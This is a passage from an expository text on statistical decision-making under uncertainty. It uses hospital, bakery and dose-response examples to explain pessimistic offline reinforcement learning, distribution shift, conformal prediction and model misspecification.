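Splitting the patients improves the worst case, since a total failure becomes impossible, and leaves the average unchanged. But it halves the posterior quantile, because the probability of some failure rises from 4 to 8 percent, which is above the 5 percent limit. A hospital that wants to avoid disasters should probably not use a posterior quantile as its only criterion.

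Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms support the form of the worst-case rule, but they do not determine how cautious to be and so do not support any particular δ. The set of distributions is whichever one fits the person's preferences, and no axiom requires it to be a 95 percent confidence set.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) argues for averaging over the posterior. Its first example is a two-armed bandit. The data contain only arm 0, which succeeds half the time, and the learned policy then has 100 rounds to choose between the arms. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the policy always picks arm 0. A policy trained to maximise the posterior average tries arm 1 for a while, then commits to whichever arm looks better.

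Ten trials of arm 1 would lose five successes on average if it never succeeds, while staying with arm 0 would lose 50 if arm 1 always succeeds. The example makes a good case for averaging, but that case depends on being able to learn from the early rounds and change course. If the hospital had to choose one treatment for everyone and could never revise the choice, averaging would mean picking the treatment with the highest posterior mean.

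Their algorithm, NEUBAY, extends this idea to robot control. It uses 100 learned models as an approximate posterior and trains a policy whose actions depend on everything observed so far in the episode. Each simulated run uses one model throughout and ends when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data. NEUBAY does not subtract a penalty, but it still uses uncertainty to limit how long each run lasts.

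Long simulated runs, often hundreds of steps, were essential. Stopping them at a lower level of disagreement cut the average score on 12 walking-robot datasets from 80.1 to 22.5. When runs were short, the critics' values were far too high, much as in the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues described.

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with earlier methods on 33 datasets.

| Datasets | Number | NEUBAY among the best |
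|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate data support | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow data support | 15 | 3 |

It had the highest average score so far on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. But the best conservative method had a higher average in all four groups of tasks. The difference was small for the 12 walking-robot datasets (83.6 against 80.1) and large for six maze datasets (64.9 against 28.8).

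Adding a penalty to NEUBAY gives a cleaner comparison because nothing else changes. On the walking-robot datasets, small penalties barely changed the average score, and the largest reduced it to 57.4. Individual results varied much more, and a penalty raised the score on one Hopper dataset from 54 to 106. On the mazes, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43 to 5. Heavy penalties also lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets, as the bandit example would suggest.

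In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) reach the opposite conclusion, that more pessimism helps when the data are poor. Their evidence for this is weak, because on three datasets from a random policy, extra pessimism changed the scores by about +3, 0 and −5 percent. Their method draws ten models, keeps the five that predict the lowest value, and gives the lowest of these the most weight. It averaged 91.0 on 18 datasets, compared with 88.2 for the best earlier method they tested.

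NEUBAY's results show that good average performance does not always require explicit pessimism, but they give no lower bound on the policy's performance. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical. They also prove that averaging can beat the worst-case rule by a definite margin, but only for a specially constructed problem in which the posterior includes the true model.

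### When the bounds agree and when a prior misleads

The choice between a posterior quantile and a frequentist bound matters less as the data grow. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the usual estimate, with the same spread as the sampling error. The theorem applies to well-behaved models with a fixed number of parameters and a prior that does not rule out values near the truth. If A had 40,000 trials with an average of 0.70, the 5 percent quantile would be 0.696 under both the uniform prior and the normal prior with mean 0.60.

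Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, use this theorem to avoid a tuned coefficient. The penalty of Jin and colleagues contains an unspecified constant c, and in a simulation with two treatments, regret depended heavily on whether c was 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. Zhou and colleagues replace c with a credible level of 90 or 95 percent:

1. Fit a Bayesian model of the reward and approximate the posterior over its weights by a normal distribution.
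2. Draw many sets of weights, and keep those inside the credible region.
3. Score each treatment by its lowest predicted reward under the remaining weights, and choose the treatment with the highest score.

In their simulation, this gave much more stable results than the penalty with a hand-set c. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the credible region also gives a valid frequentist bound in large samples.

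The number of draws can still act as a hidden coefficient, because taking more draws would make the method more cautious at the same credible level. In a linear model with 100 weights, the lowest prediction in the 95 percent region is 11.2 posterior standard deviations below the mean, but the lowest of 1,000 draws is typically only about 3.2 below it.

The theorem helps least with treatments that have little or no data, which is where caution matters most. Results from patients who receive A may provide no information about an untried treatment, however many patients there are, so the untried treatment's posterior can stay equal to its prior. Even when a treatment has some data, a confident but mistaken prior can take a long time to correct. Suppose a hospital's prior has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, but a new treatment's true success rate is 0.60. The table uses normal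 approximations.

| Trials | Datasets in which the 5 percent quantile is too high |
|---|---|
| 40 | 99.9% |
| 400 | 55% |
| 4,000 | 15% |
| 40,000 | 7% |

The Bayesian calculation is still correct given the prior, which gives a rate of 0.60 or less a probability of about 0.003 percent. A Hoeffding bound would be too high in at most 5 percent of datasets at every sample size, because it does not use the prior.

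The prior's narrow spread causes most of the problem. A prior with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.20 gives a quantile that is too high in about 8 percent of datasets after 40 trials. A hospital with records of past treatments can check its prior by computing a quantile from each treatment's first 40 patients and counting how often the later success rate fell below that quantile.

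## Sampling error and distribution shift

Suppose option A's true success rate is 0.70 while the hospital collects its records and then falls to 0.60. With the Hoeffding penalty from the comparison of A and B, the typical lower bound after n trials is 0.70 − 1.358/√n. Beyond about 185 trials, this bound usually exceeds the new rate of 0.60 and is therefore false.

| Trials of A | Typical lower bound | Chance that the bound is above 0.60 |
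|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.485 | 6% |
| 185 | 0.600 | 50% |
| 400 | 0.632 | 91% |
| 4,000 | 0.679 | over 99.9% |

The formula allows each option a 2.5 percent chance of error, and for the old rate of 0.70 the chance of error stays within that limit at every sample size. With 40 trials, the penalty happens to be large enough to cover the fall in the rate as well. More trials remove this accidental protection because they only measure the old rate more precisely.

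### Which changes the records can correct

A hospital may adopt a new policy that gives treatments to different patients and so leads to different states, or the environment may change so that the same decisions have different results. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) treats these as two separate sources of distribution shift. The penalties in ordinary offline reinforcement learning deal only with the first.

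If the hospital knows the probabilities with which its old policy assigned treatments, importance weights can correct for the difference between that policy and a new one, but they do not account for differences between last year's patients and this year's.

Some changes in the environment can also be corrected for. Suppose A works for 80 percent of younger patients and 50 percent of older ones. If two thirds of past patients were younger, A's overall rate is 0.70. If only one third of next year's patients are younger, the overall rate will be 0.60, although A works as well as before in each group. A hospital that knows the new age mix can give each younger past patient a weight of 0.5 and each older one a weight of 2, and the weighted average will then estimate the new rate of 0.60.

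Weighting reduces precision. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each record's weight. Here, the 400 records have an effective sample size of about 267.

If A's success rate instead fell in both age groups because a resistant strain had arrived, the old records would look the same, and reweighting them could not reveal the change. The new policy might even cause the resistance by giving A to everyone. In that case, importance weights would correct the shares of patients on each treatment, but the resulting estimate would still be wrong.

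### Radii that shrink and radii that stay fixed

Kuhn and colleagues note that if the radius of an ambiguity set falls to zero as data accumulate, the problem eventually reduces to ordinary optimisation under the distribution that produced the data. This is what we want if sampling error is the only concern, but it gives no lasting protection against distribution shift.

For example, if A's observed success rate is 0.70 and its new rate is 0.60, the relative entropy between them is 0.0216. A ball with Lam's radius of 3.84/(2n) contains the new rate only up to 88 trials, while the fixed radius of 0.038 from the bakery example contains it at every sample size. That fixed radius is too cautious for sampling error alone, but it could be a sensible allowance if the bakery had reason to expect a change of that size.

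Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, make the same point about most existing guarantees, which need the radius to vanish and so address overfitting. Their own analysis measures regret in the new environment. It uses a Wasserstein ball of radius r and assumes that the loss changes by at most L for each unit that the outcome moves. With high probability, regret is at most the sum of three terms:

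- **Remaining shift:** L times the distance from the new distribution to the nearest one in a ball of radius r around the old distribution.
- **Price of robustness:** the amount by which the worst case over that ball raises the expected loss of the decision that was best in the old environment.
- **Residual:** a sampling error of order 1/√n, plus the lowest achievable loss in the old environment minus the lowest in the new one.

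A larger radius r reduces the first term and increases the second. Once r is at least as large as the shift, the first term is zero. Earlier bounds, which assumed no shift, only became worse as r grew.

However, the sum of the first two terms does not always improve. Suppose demand at the bakery falls by 2 loaves every day. L is 3, and making 30 loaves, the best decision in the old environment, loses 3 for each lost sale.

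| Radius | Remaining shift | Price of robustness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A positive radius improves this bound only if the old best decision loses less than L per unit of shift in the worst case. Li and colleagues' illustration has the same limitation. For every radius below 1, the robust method makes the same choice as ordinary optimisation, and its bound is never smaller.

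They also find that there is no principled way to set the radius from the training data alone. The user needs some information about the size or direction of the shift. If the size is known, it can serve as the radius. Li and colleagues tested this on a seller of two products, with 500 random directions of shift. They limited the ball to normal distributions with different average demands, because an unrestricted Wasserstein ball would not have changed the seller's choice. The robust method's advantage over ignoring the shift tended to increase as the shift grew, although in some directions the method did worse.

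If only the direction of the shift is known, an alternative called robust satisficing can do better. The user sets an acceptable expected loss, and the method finds the decision for which any excess over that level grows most slowly as the true distribution moves away from the data. Li and colleagues prove that this gives a smaller bound than distributionally robust optimization when the user greatly underestimates the size of the shift. They also simulated ten stores facing rising demand. When advance orders were cheap and the user overestimated the shift, distributionally robust optimization led to such large orders that it cost more than ignoring the shift.

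### A separate term for each source of error

A lower bound can subtract both a penalty for sampling error, which shrinks as trials accumulate, and a fixed allowance for distribution shift. If A's success rate could fall by up to 0.10, subtracting a further 0.10 gives a lower bound of 0.532 after 400 trials and typically 0.593 after 40,000. The bound then holds as often as claimed for any fall of up to 0.10.

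Blanchet and colleagues extend this idea, which they call double pessimism, to sequential decisions:

1. Use the records to construct a set of transition probabilities that probably contains those of the old environment. This set shrinks as data accumulate.
2. Around each member of the set, include every environment within a radius ρ, which the user supplies.
3. Score each policy by its lowest value in any of these environments, and choose the policy with the highest score.

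The same reasoning applies to the two-month treatment plan, where A's lower bound was 0.602. If each probability of improvement or recovery could fall by 0.05, the bound drops to 0.528. The drop is larger than 0.05 because fewer patients improve in the first month and fewer in each group recover in the second.

Blanchet and colleagues judge each policy by its worst value across all environments within ρ of the true environment that produced the data, and they prove that regret under this measure shrinks as 1/√n. The result requires data that cover the best policy's path in each of those environments. For example, if a change could send more patients to intensive care, the hospital needs enough records from intensive care, even if few patients went there before.

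The choice of distance also affects which complications the ball can include. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A ball based on it can include complications that never occurred under the old process, but the theorem then gives no guarantee, because the data cannot cover those states. The relative-entropy version excludes such complications, and its general bound grows exponentially with the number of steps.

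Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, separate three sources of error: a finite sample, small measurement errors in any record, and a small share of records that are entirely wrong. They call the third source misspecification, but they mean bad records, while the word usually refers to a wrong model. Only the first source diminishes as data accumulate. To predict the cost of a decision, their method works as follows:

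1. Replace each recorded loss with the worst loss that a measurement error could be hiding.
2. Take the records with the lowest of these losses, up to the share that might be wrong, and replace them with the worst possible outcome.
3. Find the worst case over a relative-entropy ball of radius r around the altered records.

Suppose that up to 5 percent of A's 400 records could be wrong and that there are no smaller errors. The second step turns 20 of the 280 successes into failures, which lowers the success rate from 0.70 to 0.65. The third step, with r = 0.0048, lowers it to 0.602. With a hundred times as many records and a hundredth of the radius, the result is 0.645. If the observed rate stays at 0.70, more data cannot raise the result above 0.65.

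Bennouna and Van Parys prove that the chance of underestimating the cost of any decision falls roughly as e^(−rn), and that no other rule with this guarantee predicts lower costs. This result applies to errors that enter after sampling. If the sampled environment itself differs from the one in use, they reverse the order, allowing for sampling error first and the difference second. For A this gives 0.604, almost the same number, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only in the limit of large samples and for a decision fixed in advance. Choosing from a list would require a union bound.

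In reported tests on real stock data, the method achieved a better trade-off between risk and return than four other methods. Its settings were chosen by validation, which can account for distribution shifts only if similar shifts occurred in the historical data.

### Reweighting prediction sets for a known change

Conformal prediction needs exchangeable records, which a change in the patient mix rules out. Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee for covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each outcome given the inputs does not. Their method adapts the usual calibration:

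1. Give each calibration record a weight equal to the likelihood ratio, meaning how common its characteristics are among new patients divided by how common they were among old ones. In the age example, the weights are 0.5 and 2.
2. Add an imaginary record with an infinite score and the new patient's own weight.
3. Set the threshold at the lowest score for which records at or below it hold a share 1 − α of the total weight.

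If the ratios are correct, the prediction set contains the real outcome with probability at least 1 − α, even in small samples. The hospital can estimate the ratios from a large group of new patients before it knows their outcomes, but the theorem does not account for errors in these estimates. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), researchers have also studied a weighted method for label shift, where diagnoses become more or less common but the symptoms of each diagnosis stay the same.

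Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aerofoils, with a coverage target of 90 percent. They resampled the test data to make some inputs more common. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2 percent of the shifted outcomes on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8 percent. The weighted version's coverage varied more between splits because its effective sample size was smaller. The weighted version also used the true weights, which a hospital would not have.

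A few large weights can make guarantees very conservative. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the likelihood ratio is about 21 for one group and 0.99 for everyone else. These ratios imply that the group makes up about 0.05 percent of the old population and 1 percent of the new one. Bounds that depend on the largest ratio effectively shrink the calibration set by a factor of 21, whereas the rule of thumb for effective sample size reduces it by only 17 percent.

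For patients in the rare group, however, extreme caution is reasonable. If there are 99 calibration records, all from patients outside that group, the imaginary record has about 18 percent of the weight. The threshold for 95 percent coverage is then infinite, so the set contains every diagnosis.

A user who does not know the ratios but can put an upper bound on the size of the shift can calibrate at a stricter level. If no event's probability changes by more than 0.03, sets calibrated for 98 percent coverage still cover at least 95 percent of outcomes. This holds for any change within the bound, including a change in how well the treatment works.

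### Adjusting to drift as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid assuming a size for the shift by learning from each mistake. After prediction t, their method updates the error level:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where α is the target, miss_t is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A correct set raises the level by 0.0005.

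The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If the level falls below zero, the set includes every outcome, so it cannot miss and the level rises. If the level goes above one, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which is possible only if misses and correct sets balance over time. After T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

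(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT),

where α₁ is the starting level. If that is also 0.10, the limit is 181/T, or 0.36 after 500 predictions and 0.01 after 18,100.

In a test on stock price volatility, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year periods stayed close to the 90 percent target. A version with a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks they show because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method worked well on all 12 stocks they examined.

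Choosing the step size still requires judgement. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes the method as highly sensitive to step size, because small steps adapt slowly and large ones make coverage unstable. Suppose a sudden change raises the miss rate from 10 to 40 percent. With a step size of γ = 0.005, the level at first falls by an average of 0.0015 per prediction, so it would take at least 67 predictions to go from 0.10 to zero. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a version that adapts to changes in the size of the shift and has a bound on coverage over shorter periods that does not require the user to know that size.

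Correct long-run coverage does not guarantee useful prediction sets. A method that included every possible outcome nine times out of ten and no outcomes the tenth time would still achieve 90 percent coverage. Adaptive methods also need many predictions, with the outcome of each known soon afterward, so that errors can be corrected. They are better suited to a hospital that forecasts admissions every day than to one making a single irreversible decision, which would discover the shift only after the harm.

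### Where an allowance for change can come from

Past changes are a natural guide to future shifts if the records go back far enough. Suppose experience with similar treatments suggests that success rates move by at most 0.01 a month, and 40 patients a month receive A. If the hospital averages the last m months, the Hoeffding penalty is 0.215/√m, and the average can differ from next month's rate by up to 0.005(m + 1). The sum of these two terms is smallest at eight months, when it is about 0.12, and including older records would increase it.

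Past changes are hard to measure because sampling error also makes averages vary. With 400 patients a year and a constant success rate of 0.70, the difference between two yearly averages has a standard deviation of 0.032. A hospital that treats all of this variation as real change will set its allowance too high.

If the treatment has a short history, results from several places can help. Suppose 19 hospitals adopted A after the same trial, and each compared its success rate with the trial's. If the next hospital is exchangeable with them, there is at most a 5 percent chance that its success rate will fall further below the trial's than that of any of the 19. Each hospital counts as one observation, however many patients it treats. Similarly, the 12 sites where San Jose's job-training programme failed are a better guide to the next site than a larger trial in San Jose would have been.

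Without a comparable history or other sites, the allowance has to come from expert judgement. Experts can more easily judge whether a change could be large enough to alter the decision than estimate its exact size. The lower bounds of A and B are 0.632 and 0.585, so A stays ahead unless its allowance exceeds B's by more than 0.047. If A's records are several years old and B's are all from last month, doctors would have to judge whether A could have lost about five percentage points since its records were collected. They may know, for example, that a strain resistant to A has started to spread.

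## When the model is wrong

A lower confidence bound can be false even if conditions never change. The bounds for A and B used only each treatment's own trials, but an option with few trials of its own usually needs a model, such as a straight line relating dose to effect. The confidence set then contains only models of that kind. If the true model is not among them, the set shrinks around the one that fits best as data accumulate, so the penalty tends to zero but the error remains.

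### A straight line through a curve

Suppose a painkiller at a dose of d milligrams reduces pain by 8d − 0.4d² points on a 100-point scale. Relief peaks at 40 points at 10 mg and falls to zero at 20 mg. A hospital's records cover doses spread evenly from 0 to 10 mg, and individual results vary around the curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

With plenty of records, the best straight line is 6.7 + 4d. It is off by at most 6.7 points at the recorded doses, but at 20 mg it predicts 86.7 points of relief. The table shows typical results at 20 mg, with a penalty of 1.96 standard errors.

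| Records | Penalty | Lower bound | True relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.8 | 75.8 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 85.6 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 86.6 | 0 |

The penalty grows with distance from the data and is 2.6 times as large at 20 mg as at 10 mg. But it measures only how uncertain the line is, not whether a line is the right model. Among doses up to 20 mg, the lower-bound rule picks 20 mg at all three sample sizes and loses 40 points of relief.

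A careful analyst would probably notice the problem here, because with 100 records the estimated curvature is about three standard errors from zero. Suppose instead that relief rises by 4 points per milligram up to 10 mg and then falls at the same rate. The line fits the recorded doses perfectly, so no test on those records can detect a fault. Yet it predicts 80 points of relief at 20 mg, where the true relief is again zero.

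### A penalty that does not shrink

Let ε be the most by which the true expected reward of any option departs from the closest linear function. A valid penalty has to allow for it:

1. A least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the recorded rewards.
2. Apart from noise, each recorded reward can be up to ε away from the linear function. Together these departures can move the prediction by up to εW, where W is the sum of the absolute weights.
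3. The option's own value can be another ε away, so the total error from misspecification is at most ε(1 + W).

More records do not reduce this limit. In the painkiller example, W is about 1.7 at 10 mg and 4.6 at 20 mg. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) add εW to the upper confidence bounds of a linear bandit. In one of their examples, omitting this term leads the learner to choose the wrong action throughout the second half of the experiment.

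The best line for all doses from 0 to 20 mg misses the curve by up to 20 points, so ε is 20. With 100 records, the corrected lower bound is −35 at 20 mg and −11 at 10 mg. The rule picks about 7.6 mg, where the true relief is 38 points. But an analyst who estimated ε from the recorded doses would find a line within 5 points of the curve at those doses. With ε = 5, the lower bound at 20 mg is 48, which is still too high, and the rule still picks 20 mg.

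The extra term grows with the number of features d. Lattimore and colleagues show that a learner who can choose which options to test can keep W below √(2d). If there is no noise, the learner can find an option within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also prove that getting much closer can require testing a number of options that grows exponentially with d. Ordinary prediction does not have this √d factor because it averages the error over typical cases, while a decision rule may pick the case where the error is largest.

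In a bandit with n rounds, total regret includes a term of order εn√d, so the average loss per round need not fall to zero. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) proves that a single option whose reward deviates from the linear model is enough to cause this for any algorithm with the best possible regret on truly linear problems. A wrong model can still lead to the right choices, though, if it ranks the options correctly. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) describes work on misspecified problems where average regret shrinks to zero.

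### Fixed datasets and long horizons

For single decisions learned from a fixed dataset, *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) adds two terms to the usual regret bound of twice the penalty on the best policy. They are the model's average error on the best policy's actions and its average error on the chosen policy's actions. The second term removes the main advantage of lower bounds, which was that regret did not depend on how well the data support the chosen option. In the painkiller example, the two errors are 6.7 points at 10 mg and 86.7 at 20 mg. Lee and colleagues note that users generally do not know these errors, or even a useful upper limit on them.

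Errors also build up over a sequence of decisions. Lattimore and colleagues study a learner who can sample any state and action, with features that approximate every policy's value function to within ε. They bound the loss at order ε√d/(1 − γ)². With d = 100 and γ = 0.95, this bound, ignoring constants, reaches 20, the largest possible total reward, when ε is only 0.005.

Model error can cause greater loss when the data are fixed. In *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Golowich and Moitra (2024) let ε measure how far the Bellman update of a linear value function can be from linear. Their bound on regret is proportional to √ε + 1/√n, so with ε = 0.01 the misspecification term is larger beyond 100 observations. They prove that no offline algorithm can avoid the square root in general, even with two features and two steps, whereas a learner who can collect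 new data can achieve a loss proportional to ε. A tiny error can change which of two nearly tied actions looks better, and those actions may differ greatly in a direction that the data do not cover. Their proof uses a comparison policy that is not optimal, so it remains open whether the square root is necessary when competing with the optimal policy.

### Predicted gains where none are possible

A wrong model can also mislead people about a policy they have already chosen. In model-based evaluation, researchers use a model of outcomes to predict what a new policy would achieve. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined how common this practice is in *Management Science*. Their keyword search for 2015 to 2024 found 875 papers. They used a language model to narrow these to 111, then read those and kept 55 that estimated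 a model, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement.

Of the 55 papers, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those evaluated the policy with the same model that had produced it. Accuracy was the most common justification, in 25 papers, followed by stability across subsamples, in 19. Only nine papers gave a confidence interval for the improvement, and none accounted for the optimisation. Three papers planned for the worst parameters near their estimates, which helps little if the model has the wrong form.

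Bastani and colleagues then show that the usual justifications are not enough. In their first example, an outcome rises in a straight line with the treatment level t, reaches 1 near the top of the range, and drops to 0 at t = 1. Suppose the peak is at t = 0.99 and an experiment collects unlimited data, with levels assigned uniformly at random. A line fitted through the origin has a mean squared error of only 0.003. But choosing the level with the highest prediction gives t = 1, where the line predicts 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. Sample splitting, which removes the ordinary optimizer's curse, does not help, because both halves of the data give the same line. Unlike 20 mg in the painkiller example, t = 1 is within the range of the data.

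In the second example, the model class contains the true model. The outcome is b times a patient characteristic x, plus noise, and the choice between treatments 0 and 1 has no effect on it. Nearly everyone received treatment 1, so x and "x times treatment" are almost identical in the data. Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients to stabilise them, divides b equally between their coefficients. The fitted model therefore recommends treatment 0 for patients with negative x and predicts an average gain of about 0.2b, although the real gain is zero. In the theorem, treatment 0 becomes rarer as the dataset grows. Bastani and colleagues accept that the false gain eventually disappears in a fixed, well-specified problem, but real datasets may be far from that point.

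Their simulation is based on a 2018 study that proposed assigning refugees to locations by predicted employment. Each simulated refugee's chance of employment was the average of one number for the refugee and one for the location. When every place is filled, these numbers have the same total under any assignment, so no assignment can raise expected employment. The researchers trained models on 33,000 refugees, assigned another 1,000 among 43 locations, and repeated this 250 times.

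Model-based evaluation with the same kind of model as the original study gave false gains of around 60 percent, within the range of 22 to 75 percent reported in published studies of refugee matching. Two other kinds of model gave smaller false gains. Retraining on resampled data removed most of the false gain for one kind of model but not for the other two. Importance weighting was correct on average, but its estimates varied too much to be useful.

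The simulation shows that model-based evaluation can report a large gain when there is none, but not that the published gains were false. Bastani and colleagues say so themselves, and they sent their criticism to the original researchers before publishing it. Several of those researchers responded with model-free estimates in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). On the original US data, where 33.7 percent of refugees found work, they estimated these gains:

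| Method | Gain, percentage points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | – |
| Importance weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Doubly robust, location-specific weights | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

They conclude that the optimizer's curse did not drive the original result, and suggest that their models may have understated the differences between locations. The similar estimates are reassuring, but the first two intervals in the table include zero gain. Across all their set-ups, the importance-weighted estimate ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points. The estimates also depend on the assumption that no hidden factor influenced both placement and employment. The researchers support this assumption with empirical checks and conversations with the resettlement agency.

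A randomized trial in Switzerland gives stronger evidence that matching works. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithmic recommendations with a simulated version of the existing procedure for 2,000 refugee cases. Over three years, the algorithm raised the share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.05 to 4.33) from 22.3 percent.

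The 2018 study's model-based estimate for Switzerland was a gain of 11 points in third-year employment, while the closest figure from the trial is 4.6. The two are not directly comparable because the trial had stricter quotas and fewer predictors, and took place partly during a pandemic. For the policy the Swiss authorities used, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points among refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, and the trial measured 3.9. The model also predicted a gain for those placed in 2020 and 2021, but the measured effects were indistinguishable from zero.

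### Hidden causes, dependent records and impossible truths

Even a perfect model of the recorded variables can be wrong about treatments if doctors acted on something they did not record. Suppose half of all patients are strong. Treatment A works for 90 percent of strong patients and 50 percent of weak ones, and B's success rate is 5 percentage points lower in each group. Doctors give B to 80 percent of strong patients and 20 percent of weak ones, without recording who is strong. B's recorded success rate is then 77 percent and A's is 58 percent, but the rates would be 65 percent for B and 70 percent for A if each were given to all patients. With more records, the lower-bound rule becomes more likely to pick B. Held-out records and importance weights based on the recorded variables have the same bias.

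Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the decision. Let D be the difference in success rates, on the same treatment, between the patients whom doctors chose for B and the others. Half of all patients received each treatment, so B's true overall rate is 0.77 − D/2 and A's is 0.58 + D/2. A is better if D exceeds 0.19, and in this example D is 0.24. The records don't show D, so doctors would have to judge whether the patients they chose for B could have been healthy enough for D to exceed 0.19. The analysis also covers only the hidden cause that someone thought to include, so it would not reveal a wrong dose curve or a faulty outcome measure.

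Dependent records can make the penalty too small even when the estimate is right on average. Suppose A's 400 patients were in 20 wards of 20, and results within a ward have a correlation of 0.1. The 400 patients then give only as much information as about 138 independent ones, so the standard error is 1.7 times as large as the usual formula gives. Even 40,000 patients in the same 20 wards would give only as much information as about 199. A hospital that does not know the correlation can treat each ward's average as one observation, as long as the wards are independent. A's Hoeffding penalty then rises from 0.068 to 0.304.

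A Bayesian prior can exclude the truth too. Suppose a hospital is sure that a treatment's success rate is either 0.7 or 0.8, with equal prior probability, but the true rate is 0.5. After 50 successes in 100 trials, the posterior odds are about 800,000 to 1 in favour of 0.7, and every posterior quantile at the usual levels is 0.7. More data would eventually outweigh a strong prior that allowed for the true rate, but can't correct one that gives it zero probability. Planning for the worst model in the posterior doesn't help either, because both models are too optimistic. The hospital could still find the mistake by checking the model against the data, since 50 successes would be very unlikely at a rate of 0.7.

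### What the remedies cost

A larger model class fixes the original painkiller example. If the analyst adds a squared term, the penalty at 20 mg with 100 records rises from 10.8 to 58, and the rule picks about 8.5 mg, where the true relief is 39 points. Bringing the penalty back to 10.8 would take about 29 times as many records. But if relief turns sharply at 10 mg, the squared term stops protecting against a bad choice once there are enough records. With 10,000 records, the lower bound at 20 mg would be 74, although the true relief there would be zero.

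In sequential problems, a table with a separate entry for every state removes the approximation error if the data cover all states. According to *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the data required then grow polynomially with the number of states.

The data also can't always be used to determine which class to use. Lee and colleagues prove that no selection method can always come close to the best available balance of approximation error, model size and data support. Choosing the class that best predicts held-out records has a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on how well the data support the worst-supported policy. It also includes an error term that shrinks as the fourth root of the number of held-out records, so halving that term takes 16 times as many records.

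An explicit allowance for ε keeps the bound valid if ε is large enough, but it also loosens the bound by an amount that more data does not reduce. In the painkiller example with ε = 20, the lower bound at the chosen dose was about −8, although the true relief was 38. Bennouna and Van Parys similarly ask the user to supply the largest measurement error and the share of bad records. Data can show that such an allowance is too small for the options people have tried, but cannot confirm that it is large enough for the others.

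Model-free bounds avoid assumptions about how outcomes depend on treatments, but they use far fewer records. If all 43 locations in the refugee simulation were equally likely, only about 23 of the 1,000 recorded placements would match a new policy's recommendations. With an employment rate of 34 percent, the 95 percent margin would be about 19 percentage points either way. A doubly robust estimate can reduce this margin, but neither method can detect when a hidden cause makes the assignment probabilities wrong. For an untried option such as 20 mg, a model-free bound is the worst possible outcome.

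A new randomized trial removes hidden confounding and needs no outcome model, but it is the slowest remedy. The Swiss trial enrolled cases for three and a half years and followed each for three more, and its interval only just excluded zero. Halving the interval's width would have taken about 8,000 cases. Such a trial can also miss effects that appear only at full scale. If a refugee in the treatment group takes a job that someone in the control group would otherwise have had, the trial records a gain although total employment has not risen. The trial also cannot detect changes that happen after it ends.

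A trial can be small when the suspected error is large. If the hospital gave 20 mg to ten patients, the standard error of their average relief would be about 3 points, which is small enough to detect an error of 87 points. A million records at lower doses would not correct that error.
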